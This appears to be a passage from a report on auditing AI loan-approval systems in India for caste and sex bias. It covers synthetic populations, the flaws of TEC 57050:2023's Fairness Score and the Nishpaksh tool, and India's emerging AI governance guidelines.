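An auditor planning a survey can't count on finding exactly these percentages. If the true odds ratio is 0.26, a simple random sample of about 220 people has an even chance of putting the whole interval below 0.8. The chance is about 80 percent with 450 people and about 96 percent with 800. If the lender's true DI were 0.75, the auditor would need a far larger survey.

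### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit need to know which parts of the synthetic population come from data and which from assumptions. For the loan example, a summary could look like this:

| Item | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Tables matched | Applicants by caste, and applicants with and without documents |
| Links measured | Caste and documents, from 800 interviews, including 16 SC respondents with documents |
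| Links assumed | Caste and documents are related among applicants as they are among residents |
| Checks | Each table left out, each outside survey, and the largest error for any subgroup |
| Result | SC approval rate 8 to 18 percent, others 33 to 36 percent, DI 0.22 to 0.55 |
| Too uncertain to judge | Scheduled Tribe applicants |

The last row is there because the survey included only 12 ST respondents, two of whom had documents. The share of ST applicants with documents could be anything from about 5 to 45 percent, and their DI anything from about 0.1 to 1.3. If the auditor left ST applicants out of the report, or wrote that the audit found no bias against them, readers would probably conclude that the lender treats them fairly.

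A range can reflect sampling error, a missing link, or both, and the auditor should report the two separately. More interviews reduce sampling error, but the bounds over the feasible set, which reflect the missing link, narrow only when the auditor adds a new table, a better linking attribute or a joint sample.

The auditor should also say which subgroups they chose in advance. Bi and colleagues warn that searching for unusual groups and then testing them on the same data overstates the evidence. An auditor who tests 40 subgroups at the 5 percent level can expect about two false alarms even if the system is fair to all of them.

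### The Telecommunication Engineering Centre's fairness standard

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical standards body of India's Department of Telecommunications, issued a standard for testing the fairness of AI, TEC 57050:2023, on 7 July 2023 (OpenGov Asia, 2024). According to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation that preceded it aimed at a voluntary assessment.

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps. The assessor first uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and thresholds for the system, and finally tests it under different scenarios. The standard concentrates on tabular data and supervised learning, so it suits the loan model better than a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom work at TEC, propose extending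 it to images, text and language models.

The standard combines the chosen measures into two numbers. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, and the Fairness Score covers the whole system:

Bias Index = √( average of (measure − reference value)² )

Fairness Score = 1 − √( average of (Bias Index)² )

The first average runs over the fairness measures and the second over the protected attributes. A score near 1 is supposed to mean little bias.

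These numbers can completely miss bias against a subgroup. The lender described earlier approves half of SC members, half of others, half of women and half of men, but no SC women. If the assessor uses approval rates and enters caste and sex as separate attributes, both Bias Indexes are 0 and the Fairness Score is a perfect 1. The assessor has to enter caste and sex as one combined attribute to find the bias.

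The score also depends on choices that readers may not notice. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source tool that carries out the standard's three steps. Its DI formula divides the privileged group's approval rate by the unprivileged group's, the reverse of the usual ratio. In the loan example with documents, combining the difference in approval rates with DI minus 1 gives a Fairness Score of −0.33 with this ratio and 0.51 with the usual one.

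The Bias Index also depends on the reference value, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as the ideal value of each measure. Prakash and colleagues instead use the results of a baseline model trained to be fair. They tested the tool on COMPAS, and most of the baseline's published measures were further from zero than those of the model meant to show racial bias. Measured against zero, the Bias Index would be 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the other model. Unless the two columns refer to different attributes, the baseline was the more biased model. An audit report should therefore print the approval rates behind any combined score.

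Nishpaksh reports 95 percent intervals, which it calculates by recomputing each measure on many random resamples of the test data (bootstrapping). This is good practice with real test data, but with a synthetic population the intervals capture only the random variation from drawing people. Drawing 100,000 synthetic applicants from a population built on the survey of 200 would make the intervals very narrow without making the survey any more informative.

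The auditor can fix this by resampling the survey instead. In each round, the auditor draws 200 respondents at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, fits the new sample to the known totals, and recalculates DI. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the DI values forms an interval that accounts for the survey's sampling error. For a clustered survey, the auditor should resample whole clusters.

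The tool's questionnaire includes a question on whether the data represent protected groups adequately. An auditor using a synthetic population could answer it with the results of the four checks.

### What the national guidelines ask

The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) apply to all sectors and rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. They call for testing AI systems to ensure that outcomes don't discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. They also note the shortage of data and say developers need "reliable and representative datasets" to evaluate fairness in India.

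A synthetic population could be one of those datasets, but only if "representative" covers the links between attributes as well as the totals.

More detailed rules are still to come. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists common standards on fairness as a medium-term task and recommends transparency reports, audits and self-certification. The guidelines name TEC and the Bureau of Indian Standards among the bodies that will help. A September draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) would adopt ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report that describes ways to measure bias in AI-assisted decisions.

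Telecom companies may face firmer requirements sooner. On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India published draft guidelines that apply the national ones to its sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Comments are open until 27 November. The draft would require operators to adopt board-approved AI policies, classify systems by risk and report serious incidents, as the Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* explains. Operators would also remain accountable for AI tools they buy from other companies, which would give them a reason to ask suppliers how they tested the tools for bias and whose data they used.
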